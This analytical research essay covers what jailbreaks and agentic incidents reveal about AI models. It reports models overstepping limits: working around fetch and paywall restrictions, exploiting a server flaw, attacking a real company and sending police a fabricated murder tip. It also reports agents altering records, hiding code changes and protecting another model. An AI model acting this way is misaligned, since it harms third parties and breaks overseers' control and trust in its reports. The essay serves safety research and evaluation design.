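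Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. False belief explains much more of this case, although a careful agent would have checked before attacking.

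These experiments have some weaknesses. The researchers restarted the models partway through, so some of the later behaviour may only have continued a pattern already in the text. They also relied on language models to classify the results. Still, two models from the same company responded differently to corrected information, so the explanation for one incident may not apply to another model.

### Failures without an attacker

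Attack data cover only cases where someone tried to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes failures that no hostile user caused. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

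Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Refusal training offers little protection against this because the user asks for something innocuous, such as data from a website, and the model has nothing to refuse until an obstacle in the task gives it a reason to work around a restriction.

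In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a false tip that it had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A person given the same rules would presumably have seen that making up a tip in a murder case was wrong, even though the rules didn't mention it.

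This incident also shows why testing a model in chat does not establish that it will act safely. If a tester asked the same model in conversation whether to send the police false evidence, it might refuse every time and still not recognise the same act as a step in filling out a web page. Attack success rates in chat also do not reliably predict the rates when a model has tools. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) found that giving a small Llama model simulated tools raised the success rate of one conversational attack from 51% to 56% but lowered those of two others, from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%.

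Anthropic considers the impact of the October cases minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is, because the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate for a more serious set of tests, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate is weak evidence about everyday use, in which people seldom ask a model to hack anything.

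Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in the four break-ins it assessed in September. Excessive effort is a harder explanation to apply to other failures described on its Alignment Science Blog, in which agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. In some of these cases, the model went against the user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. No collection of jailbreaks would include these failures.

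### Users who push a model off course by accident

Ordinary users can also weaken a model's safeguards without trying to. In *Helping People When They Need It Most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured in therapy-like conversations may be part of the same problem.

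The two problems might share a cause. Someone locked out of a late parent's account might spend an hour begging a chatbot for the password "marigold" and mean every word. If an attacker typed the same messages, the model would receive the same text and be just as likely to give in. Training that makes models less responsive to pleading should therefore affect both people.

Anthropic's experiments on the break-ins suggest how this may happen. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time with one turn of its own activity in between, 40% with three turns, and never without a reminder. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. Gradual escalation may exploit a similar tendency, but these programs were acting alone for hours, so the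 link to a long conversation with a distressed person is only a plausible guess.

A distressed user differs from an attacker, who wants a particular forbidden answer and can start again after a refusal. The distressed user may return to the same conversation for weeks and want nothing forbidden. The model may fail by agreeing with a delusion or encouraging the user to withdraw from friends, which a classifier built to detect weapons questions would not flag. More refusals could make matters worse, because a person in a crisis needs a good answer.

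A fairly simple experiment could show how much the two failures have in common. With users' consent, researchers could take long conversations that ended badly and send the model the final message on its own, then again after an unrelated conversation of the same length. If the model failed after both the original and the unrelated conversation but not when the message came alone, length would be the main problem. If it failed only after the original, something in that conversation's content would be responsible. Researchers could then remove one element at a time, as they do with jailbreaks.

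### What one can infer from a jailbreak

A successful attack on a model without extra filters is good evidence that its refusals fail on similar prompts at about the measured rate. If success varies widely among prompts that make the same claims, refusal depends heavily on wording. If a model keeps helping after it has clear evidence that the user lied, the lie can't fully explain why it helped. These conclusions apply only to the prompts and model version tested.

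A jailbreak is much weaker evidence that a model has hostile goals. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests were rarely hostile on other subjects, and getting a model to write a villain's speech shows only that it can write one. Resistance to jailbreaks is equally weak evidence that a model has no hostile goals. A model that resists every jailbreak in a test may still fabricate a tip to the police, and the models trained on insecure code gave hostile answers even though they refused most harmful requests.

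It is harder to tell whether an attack reveals an existing tendency or creates the behaviour on the spot, but one can test this with a control model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be evil. The instruction was meant to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to situations without it, but the models also gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. Those harmless instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so they must have brought out something left by the insecure-code training. A jailbreak that works equally well on every model, whatever its training, shows much less about any one of them.

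Two further experiments would help separate the three views. In the first, researchers would jailbreak a model with a false claim and then give it evidence against the claim, ranging from weak to conclusive. A deceived model with good values should stop on weaker evidence when the possible harm is great than when it is small. A model with only shallow habits should respond more to how the correction is worded than to how strong the evidence is. Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5 transcript were a rough version of this experiment, with only a few levels of evidence and one kind of harm.

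In the second experiment, researchers would interrupt successful jailbreaks with the open-ended questions from *Emergent Misalignment*. If the attack had changed the character, the answers should change too, and a persona attack should change them differently from a request in Base64. The control would be an equally long piece of harmless fiction, since any story might affect the next answer. Anyone with enough computing power can run this experiment on open-weight models, but for the leading commercial models, only the developers and the testers they choose can run it with the classifiers switched off.
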